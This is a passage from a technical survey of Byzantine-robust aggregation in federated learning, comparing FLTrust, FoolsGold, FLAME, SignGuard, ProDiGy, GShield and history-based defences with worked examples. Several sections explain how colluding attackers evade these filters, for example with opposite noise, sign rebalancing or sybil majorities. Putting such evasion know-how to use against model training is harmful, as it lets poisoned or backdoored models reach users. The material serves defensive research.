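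FLTrust tolerated 90% malicious participants, but only on the non-IID digits, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this figure holds under adaptive attacks, which are optimised against FLTrust. One passage includes these attacks in the 90% claim, while a later one gives a limit of "over 40%" for them on the same dataset and roughly 40% to 60% across all six datasets. Even the lower end of that range is close to the point at which Krum and the median lose their guarantees.

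It is also unclear how strong the adaptive attack was. The attacker knows every honest update and g₀, and searches for vectors that push the average as far as possible against its normal direction. The search starts from the Trim attack and improves each malicious vector using 100 random probes. The digit model has more than 100,000 parameters, so the search covers very little of the space. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

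Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) independently retested FLTrust in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, and their findings support the results against standard attacks. FLTrust kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers with up to 40% malicious participants. They tested reversed gradients, swapped labels, noise, scaling and several optimised attacks, but no attacks that targeted FLTrust.

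### What the comparison assumes

The case for trusting a cosine with g₀ rests on three premises:

- The root data represent the task.
- The server's gradient on those data is close to the true gradient.
- Honest updates point roughly along that gradient, and harmful ones diverge from it.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the root data has to be representative by drawing a growing share of the root examples from a single class. Each cell below gives the error rate without an attack, followed by the error rate under the adaptive attack.

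| Share of root data from one class | Digits (non-IID) | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% / 6% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% |
| 40% | 6% / 8% | 12% / 16% | 18% / 27% |
| 60% | 8% / 13% | 15% / 90% | 21% / 68% |
| 80% | 11% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| 100% | 80% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

A moderate bias does little harm. A bias of 60% is more worrying, because the Fashion-MNIST model performs well until someone attacks it. An operator who checked the root data by training without attackers would probably miss the problem. In the last row, training fails even without attackers. This is probably because a model that always predicts the one class in the root data fits those data perfectly. The server's gradient then shrinks towards zero, and rescaling shrinks the clients' updates with it. Such a model would be wrong on 90% of a ten-class test set, which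 matches the table.

*XFED* (2026) repeated the bias test on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with 20% malicious participants. As the bias rose, accuracy without an attack fell and the attack did more damage. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that for Grad-BANT, a related method, the size of the trusted set mattered little but the set had to cover all the classes.

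Root data that match the population as a whole may still differ from an individual participant's data. *FoggyTrust* (2026) objects that FLTrust can give an honest update a low trust score because of this difference. In Cao and colleagues' fairly mild non-IID image tests, about half of each participant's examples came from one class and the rest were spread over the others, so the tests do not show what happens to a participant who holds only one or two classes.

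The second premise, that g₀ is close to the true gradient, is doubtful for another reason. In most of these experiments the server computed g₀ from a random batch of 32 root examples, or 64 for CIFAR-10, which makes it as noisy as a participant's gradient. For a classifier with a gradient noise scale of 20,000 images, a batch of 64 gives an expected cosine of 0.003 between g₀ and an honest update. If the noise spreads evenly over the 270,000 parameters of the CIFAR-10 model, about one honest update in twenty will have a negative cosine by chance and get no weight. If the noise is confined to 10,000 directions, more than one in three will. A zero score is then poor evidence of malice, although training can still succeed because the remaining updates point in the right direction on average.

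*ByGARS* (2020), which also scores participants using a small clean dataset, assumes that correct gradients make a small angle with the trusted gradient with high probability, but only while the model is far from its optimum. Near the optimum, the true gradient is small and noise hides its direction.

Cao and colleagues prove less than their experiments suggest. Their theorem bounds the distance between the trained model and the best one for any number of malicious participants, but it assumes that the root data and every participant's data come from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks. The remaining error grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so a model twice as large needs about twice as many root examples for the same bound. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number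 of Byzantine Attackers*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, identifies this growth with model size as a weakness of most robust methods. An intermediate step in the FLTrust proof is also loose, because even when g₀ equals the true gradient, it allows the aggregate to differ from that gradient by twice the gradient's length, which permits a step in the opposite direction.

The rule prevents such a step, because every update with a positive weight has a positive cosine with g₀, and so does their average. But an attacker can still shift the average sideways. Suppose g₀ is exactly right, 80 honest participants each have a cosine of 0.32 with it, and 20 colluders all send the same vector, which has a cosine of 0.5. The colluders make up 20% of the participants but get 28% of the weight, and the average points about 34 degrees away from the true gradient. They can do this without the root data by estimating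 g₀ from honest gradients computed on their own machines.

So the third premise fails against an informed attacker even when the other two hold. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) makes the same point with an attack called Faker, which constructs harmful updates under the constraint that FLTrust must not discard them.

### Tests that also count distance or length

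A trusted gradient can also be used to test an update's distance instead of its cosine. Cao and Lai (not the Cao of FLTrust) proposed such a test before FLTrust appeared, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2019). The server computes a noisy gradient on a small clean dataset and rejects any update whose distance from it exceeds a set fraction of that gradient's length. They proved that the model converges to a neighbourhood of the best one regardless of the number of attackers.

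In the example with g₀ = (3, 4), A lies 1.4 away from the server's vector and B 3.6 away. With a limit of half the vector's length, or 2.5, the server keeps A and rejects B. B's update has a good direction but is short, and FLTrust would ignore its length. A distance test with a limit below the full length of g₀ keeps accepted updates within a narrower cone than FLTrust does. A limit of half the length guarantees an angle of at most 30 degrees to g₀, while FLTrust allows any angle under 90. However, the distance test requires honest updates to be quite precise. A participant whose noise is three times as long as the true gradient would almost never pass, but it would get some weight under FLTrust because its cosine with an accurate reference is 0.32.

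Grad-BANT, the method from Shestakov and colleagues, instead asks whether an update's alignment with the trusted gradient outweighs a penalty on its length. For an update u, in this case a gradient, the score is

θ = g₀ · u − (Lγ/2) ‖u‖²

where γ is the step size and L limits how quickly the gradient of the trusted loss can change. The formula follows from a standard inequality for smooth functions: a step of size γ against u lowers the loss on the trusted data by at least γθ. A positive score therefore guarantees that the update would help on those data if the server applied it by itself. Zeno and BANT, two related methods, measure the loss directly.

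Suppose the gradient g₀ is again (3, 4) and Lγ = 0.5. A's update has an inner product of 24 with g₀ and a penalty of 6.25, so it scores 17.75. B's update scores 8 − 1 = 7. An update of (30, 40) has a cosine of 1, but its inner product of 250 is less than its penalty of 625, and the server rejects it because a step that long could overshoot. FLTrust would shorten the same vector to (3, 4) and give it full trust.

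The length penalty also lowers the scores of noisy honest updates. If the true gradient has length 1 and an honest update carries noise of length 3, the update's squared length is 10 and its inner product with an accurate reference is about 1. It passes only if Lγ is below 0.2, whereas an update without noise passes if Lγ is below 2. Grad-BANT smooths the weights across rounds and leaves the model unchanged when no update scores above zero.

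Shestakov and colleagues specify how close the trusted gradient must be to the true gradient G. Its squared error must be at most η₀ + η₁‖G‖², where η₁ is below 1. If η₀ is zero, the trusted gradient is always within 90 degrees of G. If η₀ is positive, as it is for a root dataset with a constant bias, such as one that lacks a class, the theorem leaves a residual error of 2η₀/(1 − η₁) in the squared gradient length (without compression). More rounds of training do not remove this error. The theorem requires neither a convex loss nor an honest majority.

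### A trial on water-treatment data

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested FLTrust by training a shared intrusion detector on sensor recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. The detector learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new reading badly. Three of the ten participants mixed recorded or fabricated attack data into their training sets so that the detector would accept those attacks as normal.

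Plain averaging admitted every poisoned update, and the detector's recall, the share of readings from the targeted attacks that it flags, fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points. FLTrust admitted 8% to 11% of the poisoned updates and limited the drop to 1.4 to 2.0 points. Recall was only about 20% without poisoning, so a 2-point drop means the detector missed about a tenth of the attack readings it would otherwise have flagged.

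These figures come from three random seeds. The same paper reports an experiment with 20 seeds, which gives better estimates. In that experiment, FLTrust admitted 22% of the updates poisoned with replayed attacks, about twice the three-seed figure, and 15% of those computed from data in which the attackers had shifted pump and valve states by five minutes relative to the other readings.

The experimental design also favours FLTrust. The ten participants hold consecutive stretches of one plant's attack-free recording, and the root dataset is another 5% slice of it. This slice has 4,734 readings, the same number as each participant has. A real operator would need a clean recording from a plant much like everyone else's. The attackers filled half of each training batch with attack data and did not try to get past FLTrust. One group adapted its data to get past a different defence, which checks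 whether readings obey physical laws such as the conservation of water in a tank.

The study is still useful evidence that an update's direction can reveal poisoned data as well as tampering with the update itself. FLTrust rejected roughly four-fifths or more of the updates from fabricated data, although Nijsse and colleagues write in their abstract that such updates "remain indistinguishable from honest contributions". The admission rate does not show how many honest updates FLTrust also rejected.

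### Cosines on encrypted updates

FLTrust requires the server to read each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Qin and colleagues address this by using two servers that must not collude. Each participant adds a random mask r to its update g and sends g + r to the first server. The second server can generate r from a random seed it shares with the participant, but it never receives g + r.

The servers can easily compute the inner product with g₀, since g · g₀ = (g + r) · g₀ − r · g₀ and each server can compute one of the two terms. If the update g is (4, 3), the mask r is (10, −7), and g₀ is (3, 4), the first server holds g + r = (14, −4) and obtains 26, while the second obtains 2 from the mask. The difference is 24, which equals g · g₀.

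The cosine also requires the length of g, which takes the most computation. Finding this length requires the product (g + r) · r, but neither server holds both vectors. The second server encrypts its mask, r, with a homomorphic scheme, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the first server can do the multiplication without seeing r. This takes one modular exponentiation per parameter for each participant. Qin and colleagues measured 2.9 milliseconds per exponentiation, so ResNet-18, an image model with 11.2 million parameters, would take about nine hours per participant if the exponentiations were done one after another.

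Some earlier schemes avoid this computation by letting participants report their own vector lengths, but a hostile participant can lie. Qin and colleagues use a random projection, which compresses a long vector into a short one while roughly preserving its length. For ResNet-18, they reduce 11.2 million numbers to 1,120, which cuts the nine hours to about three seconds. They measured 25 to 35 times less computation and 17 times less communication over the whole procedure. The model stayed accurate with 40% malicious participants. They use the compressed vectors only to calculate length, so the sign of the cosine stays exact.

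Grad-BANT uses the same kind of projection to save communication, but it computes the inner product from the compressed vectors, which can shift the cosine by as much as the chosen error tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2 would be useless where honest updates have cosines of 0.03. Reducing it to 0.02 would require compressed vectors about 100 times as long.

Qin and colleagues' scheme protects privacy only partly. The second server learns every participant's cosine and length, and the two servers can recover every update if they pool what they have. The timings are also optimistic, because the settings imply a 512-bit encryption modulus, a size first factored in 1999. A secure modulus would make each operation considerably slower.

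Comparing updates with a trusted gradient under encryption takes relatively little computation, because the servers know the gradient and need only one comparison per participant. Rules that compare participants with one another need a comparison for every pair, or 496 for 32 participants. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of one such rule, FLAME, takes 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for a single round with 32 participants and ResNet-18.

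None of this protects participants from a server that applies the filter dishonestly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it filtered by cosine as promised, which outsiders can check without seeing any update. At the scale tested, the server can produce such proofs, and others can check them, within minutes. But the server itself sees every update unencrypted, and the reference is the sum of the participants' own updates, which attackers can influence.

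## Direction compared with the other participants

Without clean data, the server can only compare updates with one another. The older approach, used by Krum and most later filters, is to treat an update that differs from the rest as suspicious. A newer approach looks for updates that are too similar. Honest participants hold different data, so their updates differ, and updates that are too similar probably come from one attacker using many accounts, which security researchers call sybils.

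Filters that reject outliers tend to exclude honest participants with rare data. If a filter instead penalizes updates for being similar, it tends to exclude honest participants whose data resemble everyone else's.

### Seven participants in one matrix

For example, suppose a model has ten parameters and every entry of every update is +1 or −1. The cosine between two updates is the number of entries on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by ten. Participants H1 to H4 are honest and hold similar data. R is honest but holds rare data. M1 and M2 belong to one attacker and send identical updates.

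| | Signs of the ten entries | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | R | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | −++++−−−−− | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H2 | +−+++−−−−− | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H3 | ++++++−−−− | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H4 | +++++−+−−− | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | −−++−+++−− | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| M1 | ++−−−−−−−− | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
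| M2 | ++−−−−−−−− | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The attackers, M1 and M2, are more similar to the four ordinary participants than R is, so any similarity threshold that removes both attackers also removes R.

### FoolsGold: penalising likeness

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed FoolsGold, which gives participants less weight the more they resemble each other. In each round the server does the following:

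1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far, Sᵢ = Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t).
2. It computes cᵢⱼ = cos(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) for every pair, and notes each participant's highest value, vᵢ.
3. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ.
4. It sets αᵢ = 1 − max cᵢⱼ and divides every α by the largest one.
5. It replaces αᵢ with κ · (ln(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, and adds the sum of all αᵢΔᵢ to the model.

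Adding up the updates lets sampling noise cancel while the effect of a shared goal accumulates. Step 3, called pardoning, protects an honest participant who happens to resemble a sybil. If the participant's highest similarity is 0.6, to a sybil whose own highest similarity is 1, the 0.6 is reduced to 0.36. Step 5 pushes weights towards 0 or 1, because otherwise an attacker could add accounts until their small remaining weights added up to a large influence. With the confidence parameter κ at 1 and the largest α already at 1, a participant whose highest similarity is above 0.62 gets no weight, and one whose highest similarity is below 0.38 gets full weight.

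If the matrix holds the cosines of the accumulated updates, M1 and M2 get a weight of 0 and R gets 1. H1 to H4 have a closest match of 0.6, so their α is 0.4 and their final weight is only 0.09. R therefore outweighs the other four honest participants combined. If R left, step 4 would restore H1 to H4 to full weight, so the harm comes from some honest participants being more alike than others.

FoolsGold does not need an honest majority, but it assumes that honest participants' data differ enough and that each class appears in at least one honest participant's data. An attacker who copied an honest participant's update exactly would reduce that participant's weight to zero along with their own. Fung and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers cannot see individual honest updates.

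In Fung and colleagues' main digit experiment, ten honest participants each held examples of one digit. Under plain averaging, two sybils who labelled their 1s as 7s made the model misread 96.2% of 1s. FoolsGold stopped the same attack with 990 sybils against ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum for that case.

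These results are early evidence, mostly from one-layer classifiers, and the main experiments left out the accumulated history. In a separate test with 80% poisoned data and a batch size of one, an attack by five sybils succeeded only when the history was left out. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) later extended the idea to networks that have no central server.

### FLAME: keeping the majority cluster

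To detect backdoors, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) returns to the older approach of suspecting participants who differ from the majority. The server computes the cosine distance, 1 − cos, between every pair of participants. It then runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and marks everything else as an outlier. With n participants, FLAME sets the minimum group size at n/2 + 1, so there can be only one group, and the server excludes everyone outside it.

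An earlier defence, Auror, split participants into two groups and dropped the smaller one. This can discard honest updates when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also evade it by having some colluders send random vectors, which form the smaller group and leave the backdoored updates in the larger group with the honest ones.

In the matrix, the tightest group of at least four is H1 to H4. FLAME removes both attackers, and R with them.

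The published algorithm compares whole local models, w(t) + Δᵢ. The cosines between these models are all close to 1 because every participant starts from the same w(t). For example, if w(t) has length 100 and two updates of length 1 are perpendicular to it, the cosine between the resulting models is 0.9999 when the updates are perpendicular to each other and 0.9998 when they are opposite. The comparison is then closer to a squared distance between the updates than to the angle between them. Lengthening an update therefore changes the result, although Nguyen and colleagues chose the cosine partly because scaling should not affect it.

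After filtering, the server shortens any remaining update longer than S, the median length of all n updates. It then averages the results and adds random noise with standard deviation λS to each parameter, with λ at 0.001 or 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues tested these steps together against an attack that trains the backdoored model to stay close to an honest one. Each cell below gives the backdoor's success rate, followed by accuracy on the normal task.

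| Defence | Reddit word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FoolsGold worked only on Reddit, where each participant's data came from a different user. It rejected none of the poisoned models on CIFAR-10, where participants held random samples of the images. This supports the view that FoolsGold depends on honest participants differing from one another, although Fung and colleagues found it effective at every level of data overlap they tried.

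FLAME stopped the backdoors, but its filter was inaccurate. Only 22% of the models it rejected on Reddit and 24% on CIFAR-10 were malicious, a share that Nguyen and colleagues call the true positive rate. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the accepted models were malicious, and the backdoor failed only because of the clipping and noise.

The theoretical argument for FLAME's noise is also weak. It relies on differential privacy, which limits how much a few poisoned examples can change the model's behaviour. But the settings correspond to a privacy parameter ε of 395 to 4,191, and even the lowest value lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of e³⁹⁵. This bound rules out nothing in practice, so the evidence for FLAME is experimental.

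### SignGuard: counting signs

Xu, Huang and colleagues designed SignGuard to exploit a weakness in the A Little Is Enough attack (*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, 2021). The forged vector can pass a cosine test, but the attack moves every entry in the same direction, usually downwards, which turns many positive entries negative.

Suppose the noise is three times as long as the true gradient, both are spread evenly over the parameters, and half the true gradient's entries are positive. The mean of each entry is then a third of its standard deviation in size. Subtracting half a standard deviation from each mean makes every entry of the forged vector negative, while honest updates still have about as many positive entries as negative ones.

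SignGuard applies two filters and keeps the updates that pass both:

- **Length.** With M as the median length, an update gᵢ passes if 0.1 ≤ ‖gᵢ‖ / M ≤ 3.
- **Signs.** The server picks a random 10% of the entries and computes the shares that are positive, zero and negative. It groups the updates by these shares with Mean-Shift, another algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and keeps the largest cluster.

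The server then shortens any remaining update longer than M and averages all the remaining updates. The method assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious, so that the largest cluster comes from honest participants.

All seven updates in the example have the same length. The ordinary participants' updates have 40% or 60% positive entries, R's has 50%, and the attackers' have 20%. If the clustering puts everything from 40% to 60% together, SignGuard removes only M1 and M2. R's update passes because the filter does not check which entries are positive. A reversed update can also pass, since reversing a vector with equally many positive and negative entries leaves the share of each unchanged.

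Xu and colleagues tested these cases with 50 participants, ten of them malicious, who trained a ResNet-18 on IID CIFAR-10 data. The attack A Little Is Enough reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy to 42.6%. SignGuard reached 92.9%, close to the 93.2% of plain averaging without an attack, and kept 95% of the honest updates and none of the forged ones. When the attackers instead reversed their gradients, SignGuard kept 39% of the malicious updates and only 69% of the honest ones, and its accuracy fell to 88.6%.

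A variant that also uses cosine similarity let through only 10% of the reversed updates and restored accuracy to 92.5%, but it discarded nearly a quarter of honest updates even though the data were IID. With clustering alone and no length filter, this variant's accuracy fell to 25% when attackers reversed their gradients and made them 100 times as long.

An attacker who knows about SignGuard could raise a random half of the entries and lower the rest, using the same pattern every round. The shift would have the same length and still be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but the share of positive entries would return to about half. Xu and colleagues left such adaptive attacks to future work. A later backdoor detector, AlignIns, checks the signs of the most important entries instead of counting the signs of all entries.

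### ProDiGy: scoring both suspicions

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combined the two suspicions in one score. For participant k, let δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ … be the squared distances to the other updates in increasing order. With N participants and f attackers, the score is the product of

closeness = 1 / (δ_f + … + δ_(N−f−1))

dissimilarity = σ / ‖μ‖

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of a small group made up of k and its f − 1 nearest neighbours. The closeness formula skips the nearest f − 1 distances so that colluders cannot raise their scores by sitting next to each other. The server drops the f lowest scorers and weights the rest by score.

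With f = 2 in the example, M1 and M2 form a group with no spread, so they score zero. An ordinary participant scores 1/32 × 0.5 = 0.016, and R scores 1/60 × 1 = 0.017. ProDiGy removes only the attackers and gives R about the same weight as the others. The formula does not work for f = 1, because each group then contains a single update and every participant scores zero.

Ergisi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with ten participants, three of them malicious, and the data split very unevenly among them (Dirichlet α = 0.1). They strengthened the older rules by first averaging each update with its nearest neighbours. The table gives accuracy with ten local steps per round and no momentum.

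| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Reversed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75% | 14% | 10% |
| Median, after neighbour averaging | 77% | 12% | 68% |
| Krum, after neighbour averaging | 74% | 14% | 68% |
| ProDiGy | 75% | 66% | 61% |

The large gain comes from an attack in which all colluders send the same vector. In the other attack, each colluder reverses the gradient of its own data, so the false updates vary as much as honest ones do and the penalty for similarity has little effect. Adding momentum made this worse, with ProDiGy at 47% and plain averaging at 64%. On handwritten characters, with 30 attackers among 100 participants, ProDiGy again led by a wide margin under A Little Is Enough (88%, against 22% for the next best rule) but lost to plain averaging under reversed gradients (79% against 87%).

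ProDiGy also needs f as an input, and f must be less than half of N. Ergisi and colleagues have not yet proved any guarantee for the method.

### GShield: a baseline from the first rounds

The rules so far judge likeness relative to the current crowd. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, instead learn how similar honest updates normally are. During the first 5 to 15 rounds, which they assume to be free of attackers, the server compares the gradients of the model's last layer by cosine and splits the participants into two clusters. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in the larger one. In later rounds it accepts participant i only if

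|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where simᵢ is the participant's similarity score and z is a fixed cut-off. The test is two-sided, so in principle it can reject updates for being too similar as well as too different. The paper does not specify how a participant's many cosines become a single score.

The experiments had 50 participants with moderately uneven data, and half of them took part in each round. Attackers relabelled one class as another. The table gives the recall for the relabelled class (the share of its examples that the model still recognised) when 25% of participants were malicious and the attack began after five rounds.

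| Dataset | GShield | FLAME | Best of Krum, median and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 77% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 84% | 55% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| EMNIST digits | 98% | 87% | 87% |

The first row is weak evidence. On that dataset, the trimmed mean had a recall of 15% with 5% attackers but 76% with 10%, which suggests that results vary widely between runs, and the paper gives no error margins.

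A fixed baseline can also go out of date. If honest gradients became noisier as a normal part of training, their directions would become less similar, and the server would start rejecting honest participants. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave continual baseline updates and colluding attackers to future work.

### Colluders who add variation

The simplest way for two sybils to look different is to add opposite noise. Instead of both sending the update a, one sends a + ζ and the other sends a − ζ. The sum is still 2a, but if ζ is perpendicular to a and equally long, the cosine similarity between the two updates is 0.

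Fung and colleagues tried this attack against FoolsGold on handwritten digits, and it succeeded when the server compared all parameters. Many of those parameters correspond to the black borders of the images, where noise doesn't weaken the attack. Comparing only the most influential 10% of parameters stopped it, but reducing the share to about 1% made honest participants look like colluders too.

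Fung and colleagues also designed sybils that track how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned updates only when that similarity is low. At the strictest threshold they reported, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest participant who held data from the targeted class. This makes the attack harder to mount, but they acknowledge that enough sybils can still defeat the defence.

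The table uses the same seven participants as before. In the middle column, M1 and M2 add noise vectors that point in opposite directions. Each noise vector has the same length as their original vector and is perpendicular to every update. In the last column, two more copies of M1 replace H3 and H4.

| Rule | Identical colluders | Colluders with opposite noise | Four identical colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
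| FoolsGold | Removes M1, M2; nearly silences H1–H4 | Gives M1, M2 full weight; nearly silences H1–H4 | Removes all colluders; nearly silences H1, H2 |
| FLAME's filter | Removes M1, M2 and R | Removes M1, M2 and R | Keeps only the colluders |
| SignGuard | Removes M1, M2 | Depends on the signs of the noise | Keeps only the colluders |
| ProDiGy | Removes M1, M2 | Removes M1, M2, narrowly | Cannot run, as f exceeds N/2 |

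Adding noise lets colluders evade FoolsGold, but it also moves them further from the other participants, which makes them easier for FLAME to detect. To get past FLAME's filter, the attackers' updates must vary enough to fill the gap between them and the honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with 80 attackers among 200 participants, each attacker poisoning a random 5% to 20% of its data. The filter rejected none of the attackers, and the paper's figures imply that it removed about 80 of the 120 honest participants. With the filter alone, the backdoor succeeded every time. Adding FLAME's clipping and noise reduced its success rate to zero.

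### Colluders who hold a majority

FLAME failed once more than 50% of participants were malicious, as its design implies. At exactly 50%, it accepted every model. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *H+* that methods without clean data typically work only when fewer than half of participants are malicious. Their own method compares random segments of each update with the result of an existing robust rule, and has the same limit when the server has no clean data.

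Suppose 50 participants train on correctly labelled images and 50 on images with two labels swapped, and both groups follow the protocol exactly. If the two groups exchanged roles, the server would receive the same set of updates, so no calculation on the updates alone can identify the correct labels. With 60 participants on one side, a majority rule favours the larger group's direction, whether or not that group is honest.

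FoolsGold can resist a majority of attackers only because it replaces the assumption of an honest majority with the assumption that attackers are more alike than honest participants. Sybils with varied updates break that second assumption, and a large honest group with similar data can break it without any attack. Whether honest participants are the majority depends on how well the operator controls accounts. At the price of one dollar per fake client in *Fake or Compromised?*, outnumbering 3,400 honest participants would cost about $3,400.

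## Direction compared with past updates

A server can't tell a small deliberate push from ordinary sampling noise in a single round, but it can over many rounds, because independent noise partly cancels while a push in a constant direction adds up.

### How a small push adds up

Suppose again that the true gradient has length 1 and honest noise has length 3. Four of 20 workers send the same forged update as before, 0.5 along the true gradient and 1.5 sideways. In the average of all 20 updates, the sideways shift has length 4 × 1.5 / 20 = 0.3. The noise from the 16 honest workers has length 3 × √16 / 20 = 0.6, twice the length of the shift.

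The total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the total noise grows only with the square root of that number. The last two columns show how far one worker's own total lies from the total of the true gradients.

| Rounds | Shift in the summed averages | Noise in the summed averages | One colluder's total | One honest worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
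| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| 100 | 30 | 6 | 158 | 30 |

After 100 rounds, the colluders have pushed the model five times as far sideways as the noise has. But if the server keeps a separate total of each worker's updates, the colluders also stand out.

### Why memoryless rules fail

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server needs such records of each worker's past updates. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names separately in each round. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean fit this description, as does an algorithm that stores the server's past averages but not which worker sent each update.

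For any such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of Byzantine workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The data are IID, so the failure doesn't depend on honest workers holding different data. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) attackers for t rounds, which is 32 attackers for 1,000 rounds with natural logarithms.

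Knowing which worker sent each update can help the server distinguish rare honest values from an attack. Suppose 100 honest workers train a model with one parameter, and each has a 10% chance per round of drawing a rare example and sending the value a instead of 0. Now suppose instead that 80 honest workers always send 0, and about ten of 20 attackers send a in each round. The server receives roughly ten copies of a per round in both cases, but the true mean is 0.1a in the first and 0 in the second. If the server tracks who sent each value, it can tell the cases apart after 100 rounds, because in the first every worker has sent a about ten times, while in the second 20 workers have sent it about 50 times each and the rest never have.

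### Worker momentum

The simplest way to use individual histories is worker momentum. At β = 0.9, it reduces the variance-to-norm ratio in the example from 3 to 0.69 but leaves a constant shift unchanged. With momentum, the colluders in the example lie 1.58 from the true gradient, while a typical honest worker lies 0.69 away, so an ordinary distance rule has a chance of excluding them. To keep their shift at half the length of the honest noise, the colluders would have to cut it from 1.5 to about 0.34.

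Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum, combined with a suitable robust rule, removes the permanent error. The average squared length of the true gradient then falls towards zero roughly as √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T), where T is the number of rounds. The proof assumes IID data and attackers who keep the same identities throughout. Longer runs also require momentum to average over more rounds.

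They paired momentum with centred clipping, which also uses history. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate, clips each worker's difference from it to a fixed maximum length, and adds the average of the clipped differences. Without momentum, centred clipping and the other rules they tested lost considerable accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the A Little Is Enough attack. With momentum and five attackers among 25 workers, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

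According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, honest workers' momenta move closer to one another but deviate from the current true gradient, because they still contain gradients from earlier versions of the model. Close agreement in a direction test therefore doesn't prove that the workers' shared direction is up to date.

### When the optimiser changes the direction

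The optimiser Muon orthogonalises a momentum matrix by setting all its singular values to 1, so weak directions contribute as much to the step as strong ones. If the honest momentum for a small layer is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, and attackers change it to 10 and −0.1, the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.9998. Muon turns them into steps with diagonal entries (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

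A short enough attacked step still lowers the loss, because its inner product with the honest matrix is 9.9, compared with 10.1 for the honest step. But it moves the wrong way along the second direction. A cosine test would miss this reversal if applied to the momenta and exaggerate the harm if applied to the steps.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* tests the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The server combines the momentum sent by workers using a geometric median of small groups, then applies Muon. Under an adaptive directional attack, a ResNet-18 reached 74.0%, compared with 41.3% for the next-best optimiser using the same aggregation. Much of this gap comes from Muon training faster. When Muon and a simpler normalised method continued from the same trained model, a strong reversed-gradient attack left Muon at 85.0% and the simpler method at 82.4%,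 and Muon's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points less.

Average accuracy also hides damage to individual classes. The adaptive attack lowered Muon's overall accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0% and its accuracy on the worst class from 72.4% to 25.1%.

### The safeguard method

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, have the server keep the totals itself and remove workers who drift. Each round of their method, SafeguardSGD, has four steps:

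1. The server adds each worker's gradient to two running totals, one over a short window of rounds and one over a long window.
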